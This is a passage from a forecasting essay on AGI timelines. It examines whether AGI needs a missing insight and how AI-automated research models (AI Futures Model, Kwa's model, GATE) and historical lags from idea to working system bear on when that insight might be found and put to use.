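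As a rough calculation, suppose one idea in 10,000 works. A test on a small model passes every idea that works and 5% of those that don't, so about 500 bad ideas go on to a test on a large model. If small tests cost $1,000 each and large ones $1 million, the small tests cost $10 million in total and the large ones about $500 million. If AI made the small tests free, the total would fall by only about 2%.

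A judge who could pick out the better ideas before the large tests would help far more. The next table assumes that the judge keeps the more promising half of the ideas that work. It uses the judge's accuracy on pairs of ideas to estimate how well the judge screens out bad ones, assuming that the judge's ratings of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width.

| Judge | Picks the better of two ideas | Large tests per success |
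|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 500 |
| Best model in *TASTE* | 60% | 360 |
| People in *TASTE* | 77% | 150 |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 1 |

All the figures except the two accuracies are invented, and ranking safety proposals may not be much like ranking learning algorithms. But the last row is close to the situation in automated theorem proving, where a hundredfold increase in ideas helps enormously because only correct proofs pass the check. When ideas are judged poorly and tests take a lot of compute, the same increase mostly leaves more ideas waiting for chips to test them.

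The table is also too kind to the small tests, since it assumes that they pass even an idea that only works at scale.

Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof, that its methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. This seems right for much of AI research. Training speed, benchmark scores and the cost of running a model are easy to measure, and work on them looks more like the ten failures than like *TASTE*.

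Whether a missing insight is testable in this sense depends on which ability is missing. Data efficiency is the easiest to test. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has already set the challenge of matching current LLMs with 300 times less training data, and anyone can compare the results.

Continual learning is harder to state as a testable problem, but it may be possible. One could give a model a month of work in an unfamiliar field, then check whether it performs better than a fresh copy with the same notes. Each test would take a month, or at least a lot of computing power.

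Originality is the hardest to search for. Hassabis's Einstein test has a clear pass mark, but every attempt requires a new training run. The test also gives almost no partial credit, so the search would have almost no guidance until an attempt passed.

### What AI does well and badly

As of December 2026, AI is excellent at solving problems that somebody has already stated precisely. It is also better than people at reading across distant fields and at persisting with an approach that experts consider hopeless. Bloom and his co-authors saw both strengths in the unit distance proof. Both would help greatly if the missing insight is already in a neglected paper or in an approach that the field dropped too early.

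AI is much worse at deciding what is worth doing. The evidence includes the *TASTE* scores and Anthropic's finding that models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when the researcher had chosen well. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" and had failed on other major problems. The second limit didn't last long, since OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the behaviour of fluids, in September, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI has shown less sign of progress in building theories and asking interesting questions, though Gowers expects it to become good at both soon.

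Moshkovitz thinks that mathematics could become heavenly for people who have creative ideas and use AI to help check and carry them out. The same division of labour would suit the search for a missing insight. People would have to turn a vague complaint about LLMs into a target that a program can score, and decide which unimpressive early results deserve an expensive trial, both of which AI now does badly. The second job is probably harder, as the long neglect of neural networks suggests.

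The discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence against the general form of the circularity objection, because AI produced ideas that experts had looked for and missed. They support a large speed-up if someone can devise a faithful test for the missing insight that takes few resources to run. Otherwise, the search still depends on the kind of judgement that *TASTE* tries to measure, and the best evidence that AI has this judgement is a score of 60% that newer models failed to repeat.

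## Two-stage models: AI automates research, then research finds the rest

The missing insight may arrive soon even if AI doesn't yet have good judgement about unproven ideas. On one popular view, current methods can't reach AGI but can automate most AI research. Research would then speed up so much that it would soon find whatever AGI still needs.

A two-stage forecast adds the time until AI can do nearly all AI research to the time the faster research then takes to find the remaining ideas. Suppose automation arrives at the end of 2029, the ideas still missing by then would take another 20 years at the old pace, and automated research goes ten times as fast. Research then finds them by the end of 2031, or by the end of 2033 if they would have taken 40 years at the old pace. The date depends mostly on when automation arrives, so modelers put most of their work into forecasting that.

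### The first models of automated research

Tom Davidson built his Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and Epoch AI's GATE followed in 2025. Both start from the effective compute needed to train an AGI, which they base on estimates of how much computation it would take to train a human brain. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a lab can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding algorithms that need half as many.

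They then divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. AI can do a fifth of the tasks at some level of effective compute below the requirement, and all of them at the requirement. Each task that AI takes over speeds up research, which raises effective compute, so AI can take over more tasks.

The Full Takeoff Model originally gave AGI in 2040 with Davidson's inputs, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Chips and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and newer data move the median up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs.

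In both models, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, regardless of which ideas the field has discovered. Someone who thinks the brain learns by an undiscovered method can represent this in the models only by raising that level.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a three-stage model in December 2025. It uses a trend in AI capabilities instead of a comparison with the brain.

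The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a company's human coders. The forecast starts from METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the coding tasks that AI can usually complete. The simplest version extrapolates the growth in time horizons until they are long enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo first guessed that this requires a horizon of three years of work.

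The model then adjusts the trend. Growth in chips and staff may slow in a few years, while AI's help with research may make the trend steeper. The time horizon should also grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's inputs in December 2025, the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2029 under this last assumption and in 2034 under steady exponential growth.

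In the second stage AI catches up with people in research taste. The model's central equations are

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, and experiment throughput combines coding labour with the computing power available for experiments. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^β to keep S growing at the same percentage rate. The equation is Jones's again, with φ equal to 1 − β.

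The model sets the taste of a median researcher at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces people once its taste is better than theirs. At first it replaces only the researchers with the weakest taste, so the company's average taste rises slowly. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human's taste and can automate all AI research.

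After that, AI improves itself, and it does so faster and faster if its taste improves more quickly than research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If each doubling also makes AI's taste 1.6 times as good, the next one takes 6% less time. If it makes taste only 1.25 times as good, the next one takes 20% more time. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings speed up.

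Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, finds a similar threshold without treating taste separately. Its parameter r is lower if improvements quickly get harder to find or if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

The AI Futures Model's closest equivalent to AGI is the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The model derives this milestone by converting skill at AI research into general skill, a conversion its developers call very rough. AI could therefore still lack an ability that AI research doesn't require at the date the model gives for AGI.

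### Why the first dates moved later

The same group's earlier model, from April 2025, accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. Its median inputs gave a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder, in January 2027 if time horizons grew ever faster and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The December model gave December 2031, which is three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

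| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| New estimates of how time horizons grow | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading lab's chips and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting computing power for experiments, not just labour | 1 year later |

Part of the first change corrected a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. Under the Jones equation, a one-time doubling speeds up progress only temporarily, because the extra progress uses up the easier ideas. If effort would have doubled every year anyway, a permanent doubling eventually puts the lab one year ahead and keeps it there. AI has to keep adding more effort to keep research going faster.

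Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the model's output. In December the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of taking until after 2085, compared with after 2062 in the model. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range on both sides. He put 9% on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050.

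### How the forecasts changed in 2026

By April, Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. Time horizons were doubling faster than both had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

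In August the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on uplift and revenue, because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough. The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumed a coding uplift of 2 today, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* took as a mildly encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust.

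The agreement lasted less than three months. After METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They tried several methods:

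| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in ability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

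The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because every row uses evidence about one company and several use the same METR estimate. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic blacked out could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Another problem with the last row is that it relies on a small and unusual group of simulations, because the model considered the observed speed-up very unlikely and only the simulations that match it are kept. In the median simulation of that group, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the newer models scoring no better than chance on *TASTE*. However, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had mentioned preliminary results in August in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers. The forecast could be right about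 automating work on current methods, where answers are often checkable, and still be too optimistic about AI's ability to judge new ideas.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the METR finding is more significant than it sounds. AI's abilities grow through both better software and more training compute, but AI research only improves the software. If the overall pace has doubled, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so labour must have increased by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimated increase in labour to about ten times.

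Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits. An uplift of 2.5 can also explain a speed-up of 1.7, but only if the whole pace of progress scales with labour to the power 0.55, with no separate term for training compute. If Cotra is right, AI already helps researchers far more than that calculation suggests. She writes that naively extrapolating this acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

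Others have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028.

### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its date for the Automated Coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one of them, which sets how much faster than exponentially time horizons grow. Thomas Kwa therefore built a version with eight parameters, which METR published in February 2026. It leaves out time horizons and research taste and has two equations:

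dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E½))

As before, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and S is software efficiency. AI can do a share f of research tasks. People work only on the rest, so by Amdahl's law their effective labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f).

In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, and E½ is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly automation responds to progress. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the increase is between 4.5 and 67 times.

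A rough calculation gets close to his result. In January 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Using the midpoints of his ranges for 1/v and for the share automated at that time (37.5%), reaching 99% automation requires a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At that pace, the increase would take about 5.7 years, until late 2031. The lowest value of 1/v gives early 2029, and the highest gives mid-2034.

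The full model gives a median of mid- to late 2032 for 99% automation. It includes a slowdown in chips and hiring after 2029 and ideas that get harder to find, and these two effects outweigh the help from automation. In his simulations, the date depends most on how hard ideas are to find and how automation responds to progress. The split between labour and computing power hardly affects the date, because both grow fast.

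To be conservative, Kwa assumes that AI never automates all of the work, that no task can substitute for another, and that progress can't run away unless its inputs do. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall".

Kwa's inputs from January already look low. In July he put the uplift at Anthropic above 2, the top of the range he had used for January. But starting the rough calculation from 50% automation instead of 37.5% makes it reach 99% only about seven months sooner.

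Kwa expects research output to reach 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, mostly because of growth in computing power. With the middle values of his ranges, computing power accounts for roughly a 100-fold increase by then, and labour, including everything that AI does, for a four- or fivefold increase. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress on problems that more experiments can solve, but a weaker reason to expect someone to think of a missing insight soon.

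### Where the missing insight goes

Neither model has a variable for a specific idea that AGI requires. Both treat research as a smooth flow of improvements, based on a past trend that included the occasional big idea. They therefore assume that big ideas will keep arriving in line with that trend. If the next one is unusually hard to find, only β can represent this, and it makes every improvement harder to find, not just that one.

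A deeper problem is how the AI Futures Model measures progress. It defines a future AI's effective compute as the computing power that today's training process would need to produce an equally capable AI. On the missing-insight view, no amount of computing power would make today's process produce AGI, so AGI would require infinite effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledged part of the difficulty in August, calling the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

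Forecasters can instead allow for a missing insight when they adjust the model's output by judgement. Lifland does this to some extent by moving his forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032 and lengthening its tail, though he gives model errors and data shortages as the main reasons. In August Halstead found the model's 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The 20% left after January 2035 covers a missing insight along with everything else the model leaves out, so we can't tell from it how likely he thinks a missing insight is.

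Kwa explicitly excludes the case. His "wall" is something like a slowdown in chips and hiring around 2030, combined with no architectural breakthroughs and no useful new way for labs to spend resources. He thinks finding one or two more things to scale could keep progress going, as happened with pretraining, chat training, training models to act as agents, and the computation models use when answering. That is a reasonable argument that progress in general will continue, but it doesn't show that labs would find a particular breakthrough if AGI needed one. A lab could avoid Kwa's wall for years by improving everything else.

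Kokotajlo addresses the question most directly. He doubts most claims about the limits of current methods because researchers have overcome so many supposed limits in the last decade, but in December 2025 he singled out continual learning and data efficiency as plausible exceptions. He thought human-level performance in either could be a few years away or could require much more progress than the field has made so far. He also doubted that automating AI research requires them. A company could learn from all its deployed agents at once, which would partly make up for poor data efficiency. Long files of notes, regular model updates and quickly built training tasks might make up for weak continual learning.

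He wrote that once automation has sped up research dramatically, paradigm shifts of this kind "will start to happen soon after". If he is right, a missing insight would add only a short delay to the forecast for automation.

He also asked whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend. The effect depends on what happens without a new paradigm. Suppose the trend needs ten more doublings of four months each, 40 months in all, and each year brings a 10% chance of a paradigm that halves the doubling time. A new paradigm can only make the date earlier, but the chance of one arriving within the 40 months is just 30%, so the median stays at 40 months.

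On the missing-insight view, the trend flattens unless the paradigm arrives, so a model in which the slope can only get steeper doesn't represent that view. If the trend stalls after eight doublings and resumes only when someone finds the insight, which has the same 10% chance of happening each year, the median becomes 87 months.

### How soon "soon after" is

Kokotajlo's claim depends on how much automation speeds up research and on whether the insight gets harder to find. Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up from fully automating AI research at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, if computing power stays the same.

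The table applies those figures to the illustrative insight, with N = 20 and a search that started in 2017. It assumes that the field grows by 11% a year, that full automation arrives at the end of 2030, and that nobody has found the insight by then. The middle columns use the effort model, in which each 1% rise in total effort is equally likely to succeed. The last two columns assume that every researcher-year has the same chance of success, so the yearly chance grows with the field. Without AI, that yearly chance is 5% in 2031.

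| Speed-up from automation | Effort model: found within 1 year | Effort model: within 3 years | Equal chances: within 1 year | Equal chances: within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 20% | 10% | 29% |
| 8 | 22% | 39% | 34% | 75% |
| 32 | 41% | 54% | 81% | Over 99% |

The insight is very likely to be found "soon after" automation only in the bottom right of the table. With the median speed-up and ideas that get harder to find, it is probably still missing three years after automation. But the table holds the speed-up constant, and a lab whose AI researchers keep improving would find the insight sooner. The table also assumes that automated researchers speed up this search as much as any other, which they might not if their research taste is good only for work that can be checked.

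The effort model may also overestimate how long the search would take, because it gives failed effort by people and by AI equal weight. If AI is better than people at some kinds of search, as the mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest, earlier human failures are weaker evidence about how long AI will take.

Under the two-stage view, someone can believe that an insight is missing and still expect AGI soon. Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI lacked the core of learning that an AGI must have. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected superintelligence by 2030. He could consistently hold both positions if he expected automated research to find what is missing.

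### If automation needs the insight too

If AI can't automate research without the missing insight, people have to find the insight first, with whatever help they can get from the incomplete AI.

Continual learning is the missing ability most likely to keep AI from automating research. If notes and frequent retraining can't replace it, AI may do most research tasks well but still need people to run the projects. A lack of originality could have the same effect if research depends on a few decisions that only people make well.

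We can put this into Kwa's model by giving f a ceiling below 100%. With a ceiling of 90%, labour can be multiplied by at most ten, however much effective compute grows. The next table shows how such a ceiling would affect the search for the illustrative insight. It uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and assumes that AI is already at the ceiling at the start of 2027, which is generous in the lower rows.

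| Most research that AI can do | Labour multiplied by | Search goes faster by | Insight found by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 42% |
| 80% | 5 | 2.4 | 49% |
| 90% | 10 | 3.5 | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 12.6 | 64% |

So automating the last few percent of the work matters more than automating the first half. Raising the ceiling from nothing to 50% adds five percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds eleven. With a ceiling of 80%, everyone in the lab would find AI extremely useful, but the forecast for the insight would hardly differ from one that ignores AI.

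The speed-up at Anthropic already rules out the lowest ceilings, at least for work on current methods. A speed-up of 1.7 with the same exponent requires 2.6 times as much effective labour, so AI is doing the equivalent of at least 62% of the work. Cotra's tenfold uplift would put that share at 90% or more. People who think automation needs the missing insight must place the ceiling higher than they needed to a year ago, or argue that the search for new ideas has a lower ceiling than the rest of research.

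An insight found late could still lead to AGI very quickly. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that if automation takes a long time to arrive, progress afterwards should be extremely fast, because a huge stock of chips will have built up by then. The first methods that work would probably also be inefficient, leaving a lot of room for easy improvements. In that case, nearly all of the remaining wait for AGI would come before the discovery.

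## The time from a new idea to a working system

Estimates of the development lag, the time between discovering the missing insight and having a system that uses it at full strength, range from almost nothing to well over a decade. For the illustrative insight, in a field that grows by 11% a year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 35% if the lag is one year, 29% if it is three years and 15% if it is seven.

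### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 65 months later, in November 2022. ChatGPT is a convenient end point because it was the first transformer product to reach a mass audience. Labs have since got far more out of the same design, so the lag would be longer under a strict reading of "full strength".

Scaling up took roughly the first 36 months. OpenAI built GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, each much larger than the last. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in 2017, and nobody trained a language model on that scale until 2020. The chips already existed, but few people wanted to spend that much on language. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 hadn't fully persuaded him. His team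 switched to language models only after GPT-3.

About 19 months of engineering followed, until OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at the beginning of 2022.

Finding a use for it took the last ten months. OpenAI already had models that followed instructions, but Schulman found that "complete this text helpfully" was a confusing goal for the model and for the people who rated its answers, whereas everyone had an intuition about how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation. The product work needed few people. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* describes a handful of engineers, designers and researchers taking over a room with OpenAI's president and trying out ideas quickly.

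According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, Schulman thinks that with hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, which would have cut the lag to a year or two. But they would have needed to know that scaling would work, which data to use and how to train on people's ratings, and learning those things took much of the five years.

### Ideas that only look good at scale

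The transformer's full value also took time to become clear because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for a fairly easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. They estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models.

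The same is true of later ideas. Epoch AI notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, work best at large scale. The researcher Ross Taylor told the newsletter Interconnects that most public research on reasoning models had been unhelpful because the researchers lacked the computing power to see what matters. So the lag depends partly on who has the idea. A university group may have the right one for years without being able to show it.

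### Reasoning training and other cases

Reasoning training had a shorter lag. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and OpenAI released o1, the first model with large-scale reasoning training, in September 2024. For part of that time, many researchers doubted that reinforcement learning would work well on language models, and Interconnects lists 2023 as a year of doubt. OpenAI had committed to the approach despite this doubt by the end of that year, at least nine months before it released o1. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, credits only four people with driving the initial ideas.

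| Idea | First appeared | System that made its value clear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.4 years |
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2.7 years |

(The 1970 date is for the mathematics. Backpropagation became well known in AI in 1986, which would make the gap 26 years.)

The gaps get shorter further down the table, but the ideas also get smaller. Chain of thought led to an extra stage of training for existing models, so OpenAI could keep nearly everything else when it built o1. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months later, because competitors can copy an addition very quickly once they know it works. The table is much weaker evidence for how long it would take to replace the transformer, since the only comparable case is the transformer replacing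 the LSTM.

### Why the next lag might be shorter

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the field spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that it has now done this work. He thinks that if somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

The available hardware supports his view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The largest training run with a known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The largest runs took about five years to grow that much, but a new method could use today's hardware without going through the same period of growth.

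Finding someone willing to commit resources to a new idea is the harder part. The computing power to train a model like GPT-3 was available in 2017, and the delay until 2020 was largely because nobody had committed it. Labs are richer now and have seen a neglected idea become hugely successful, so they should be quicker to try the next one. But they also have a very profitable method to protect, which may make them slower.

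Software built since 2018 would help too, but how much of it would carry over is unclear. In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal pointed out that engineers have tuned today's tools for today's models, and compared counting those tools towards a new paradigm to expecting the work on Google search to have made LLMs instant. Byrnes replied that some of that earlier work did help. Tools for running software across many machines came out of the "big data" years, before deep learning took off, and he said machine-learning researchers would have made slower progress without them.

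### Fitting an idea into a training system

One participant in the online debate about very short timelines that began in December 2024 argued that it is extremely hard to make even a good idea work with everything else in a lab's training system. For example, a new method may need the model's internal data in one format, while an existing trick makes training much faster by keeping the data in another. The lab then has to give up one of them or find a clever way to reconcile them. A leading model depends on many such tricks, and a bad choice can ruin a run that costs millions of dollars. In this participant's view, only senior researchers who understand the whole system can add a big idea to it.

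Another participant replied that most of the labour at AI companies is engineering, which fast, cheap AI engineers could do. That reply looks stronger now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But many conflicts between tricks appear only in large runs, so a lab that codes faster still has to wait for chips.

The integration argument applies most directly to an idea that has to be added to the existing system. A complete replacement could avoid some of the conflicts, but it would lose years of tuning and might look worse than the old method until people redid that work.

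### Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years

Byrnes expects a much shorter lag than Alexander does. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once a brain-like method does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which by his reading puts the same step at millions of person-years. A company with 10,000 researchers would need a century to do one million person-years of research, so the *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI doing most of it. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years without help from AI.

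He gives several reasons. The brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, since it has to fit in the genome. LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would therefore look unimpressive until it was nearly complete, and a system that could reach human level could surpass it with a little more training. Neuroscientists have also written roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become easy to use once somebody understood the outline.

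Byrnes also expects the method to need about a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022, or around 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than AlphaGo Zero used. He guesses that training from scratch to adult level would take a couple of weeks, and the whole step zero to two years.

Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, doubted nearly every part of this. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research. He expects weaker versions of a new method to come first, running on very large clusters and probably mixed with LLMs. These might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take a while. From AlphaGo Zero's results, he estimated that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

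If Byrnes is right about the starting point, that last figure is less of an obstacle, because 300 times 2 × 10²² is still only about 1% of Grok 4's training run. If the first working version already uses all of the largest cluster, the same increase would take two to three and a half years at the recent growth rate of about five times a year.

Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the small improvements made to transformers since 2017 and found that, together, they made training less than ten times as efficient. Most of the progress they could account for came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the transformer itself, and a better balance between model size and data. This fits Byrnes's view that the many small LLM improvements matter less than people think. It also means that a simple idea needed a huge increase in computing power before its value was clear, as Greenblatt argues.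 Byrnes replies that this reliance on data and computing power is peculiar to LLMs, a claim nobody can check until a brain-like method exists.

### Whether seven years is enough

By contrast, Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, thought that even if somebody found the right new paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to lead to a working AGI within seven years of its conception.

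Byrnes answered that it would have sounded absurd in 2018 to predict that an approach found in one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both things happened. He suggested starting at about even odds that a new paradigm takes seven years or less.

Bouchard had a good reply. If LLMs aren't a path to AGI, seven years of work on them didn't produce AGI. If they are, forecasts from late 2025 of another two to seven years implied a lag of 9 to 14 years. Even if LLMs reach AGI by the end of 2027, that will be ten and a half years after the transformer. But those years include scaling up that a new method could partly skip, so they are weak evidence of how short the lag could be.

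Bouchard admitted that the seven-year claim rested mostly on intuition, and offered other comparisons. Backpropagation took about four decades to yield good results. LeCun published a research plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also published a plan in 2022, and gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Bouchard treated these dates as ambitions, so he thought they were probably too early. Byrnes pointed out that researchers can also be far too pessimistic about their own work, citing Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was 50 years away and flew two years later.

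(Bouchard's post also held it against LLMs that they had made no new scientific discovery. The discoveries of 2026 have overtaken that, but it doesn't affect the argument about the lag.)

Late in the exchange, Byrnes removed much of the disagreement by distinguishing between a research programme's first and last obscure papers. He accepted that it takes far longer than seven years to get from the first one to superintelligence, but his claim was about the time from the last one, after which the work is too impressive to ignore.

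Forecasters have to choose what counts as "discovery" and use that definition consistently. If it means the first paper, the lag before a working system must include the years when the idea got little attention. If it means the moment when the field takes notice, the lag can be short, but the intervals between past advances must also run from one moment of recognition to the next. Combining a hazard rate based on first papers with Byrnes's two-year lag leaves out the years of obscurity. Counting those years in both the hazard rate and the lag would make the forecast too late.

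### If the idea is already in print

Byrnes suggested that the next paradigm may be ten years old or more, since many small groups have long worked on alternatives to LLMs. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" but added that whoever wrote the key paper probably couldn't get funding. Investors have since put billions into neolabs, which makes funding less of a problem.

AI could help a great deal here, since a lab could have agents read old papers, rebuild the methods and test them on small models. Using the invented figures given earlier for small and large tests, finding one working idea would cost about $510 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's current yearly spending on computing.

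The search would find only ideas that pass the small test. The transformer would probably have passed, since it already beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 on Gundlach and colleagues' easy target. Chain-of-thought prompting would have failed, because at first it helped only the largest models.

### What AI can shorten

AI labour shortens engineering most. Agents can write the code for a new method, make it run efficiently, track down conflicts with the existing system and build products around the result. They help less with the decision to commit to an unproven idea, which still depends on judgement.

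Large training runs are harder to speed up. The longest runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs much longer than a year are unlikely. A new method probably needs several runs of increasing size, and researchers need the results of each one before they design the next. Testing after training also takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after Schulman's colleagues had found the early versions brilliant but unreliable.

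The next table takes an invented lag of three years and speeds up the parts that AI helps with.

| Part of the lag, in months | No AI help | Engineering 5 times as fast | Noticing the idea also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the idea and betting on it | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Engineering and integration | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Training runs, one after another | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Testing and release | 3 | 3 | 3 |
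| Total | 36 | 26.4 | 20.4 |

If AI did the first two parts instantly, a year would remain. More chips could shorten the training runs if the method can use them all at once. If Byrnes is right that a run takes only a couple of weeks, the nine months might shrink to one or two, and noticing the idea would then be the longest part of the wait.

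## Combining the parts into one forecast

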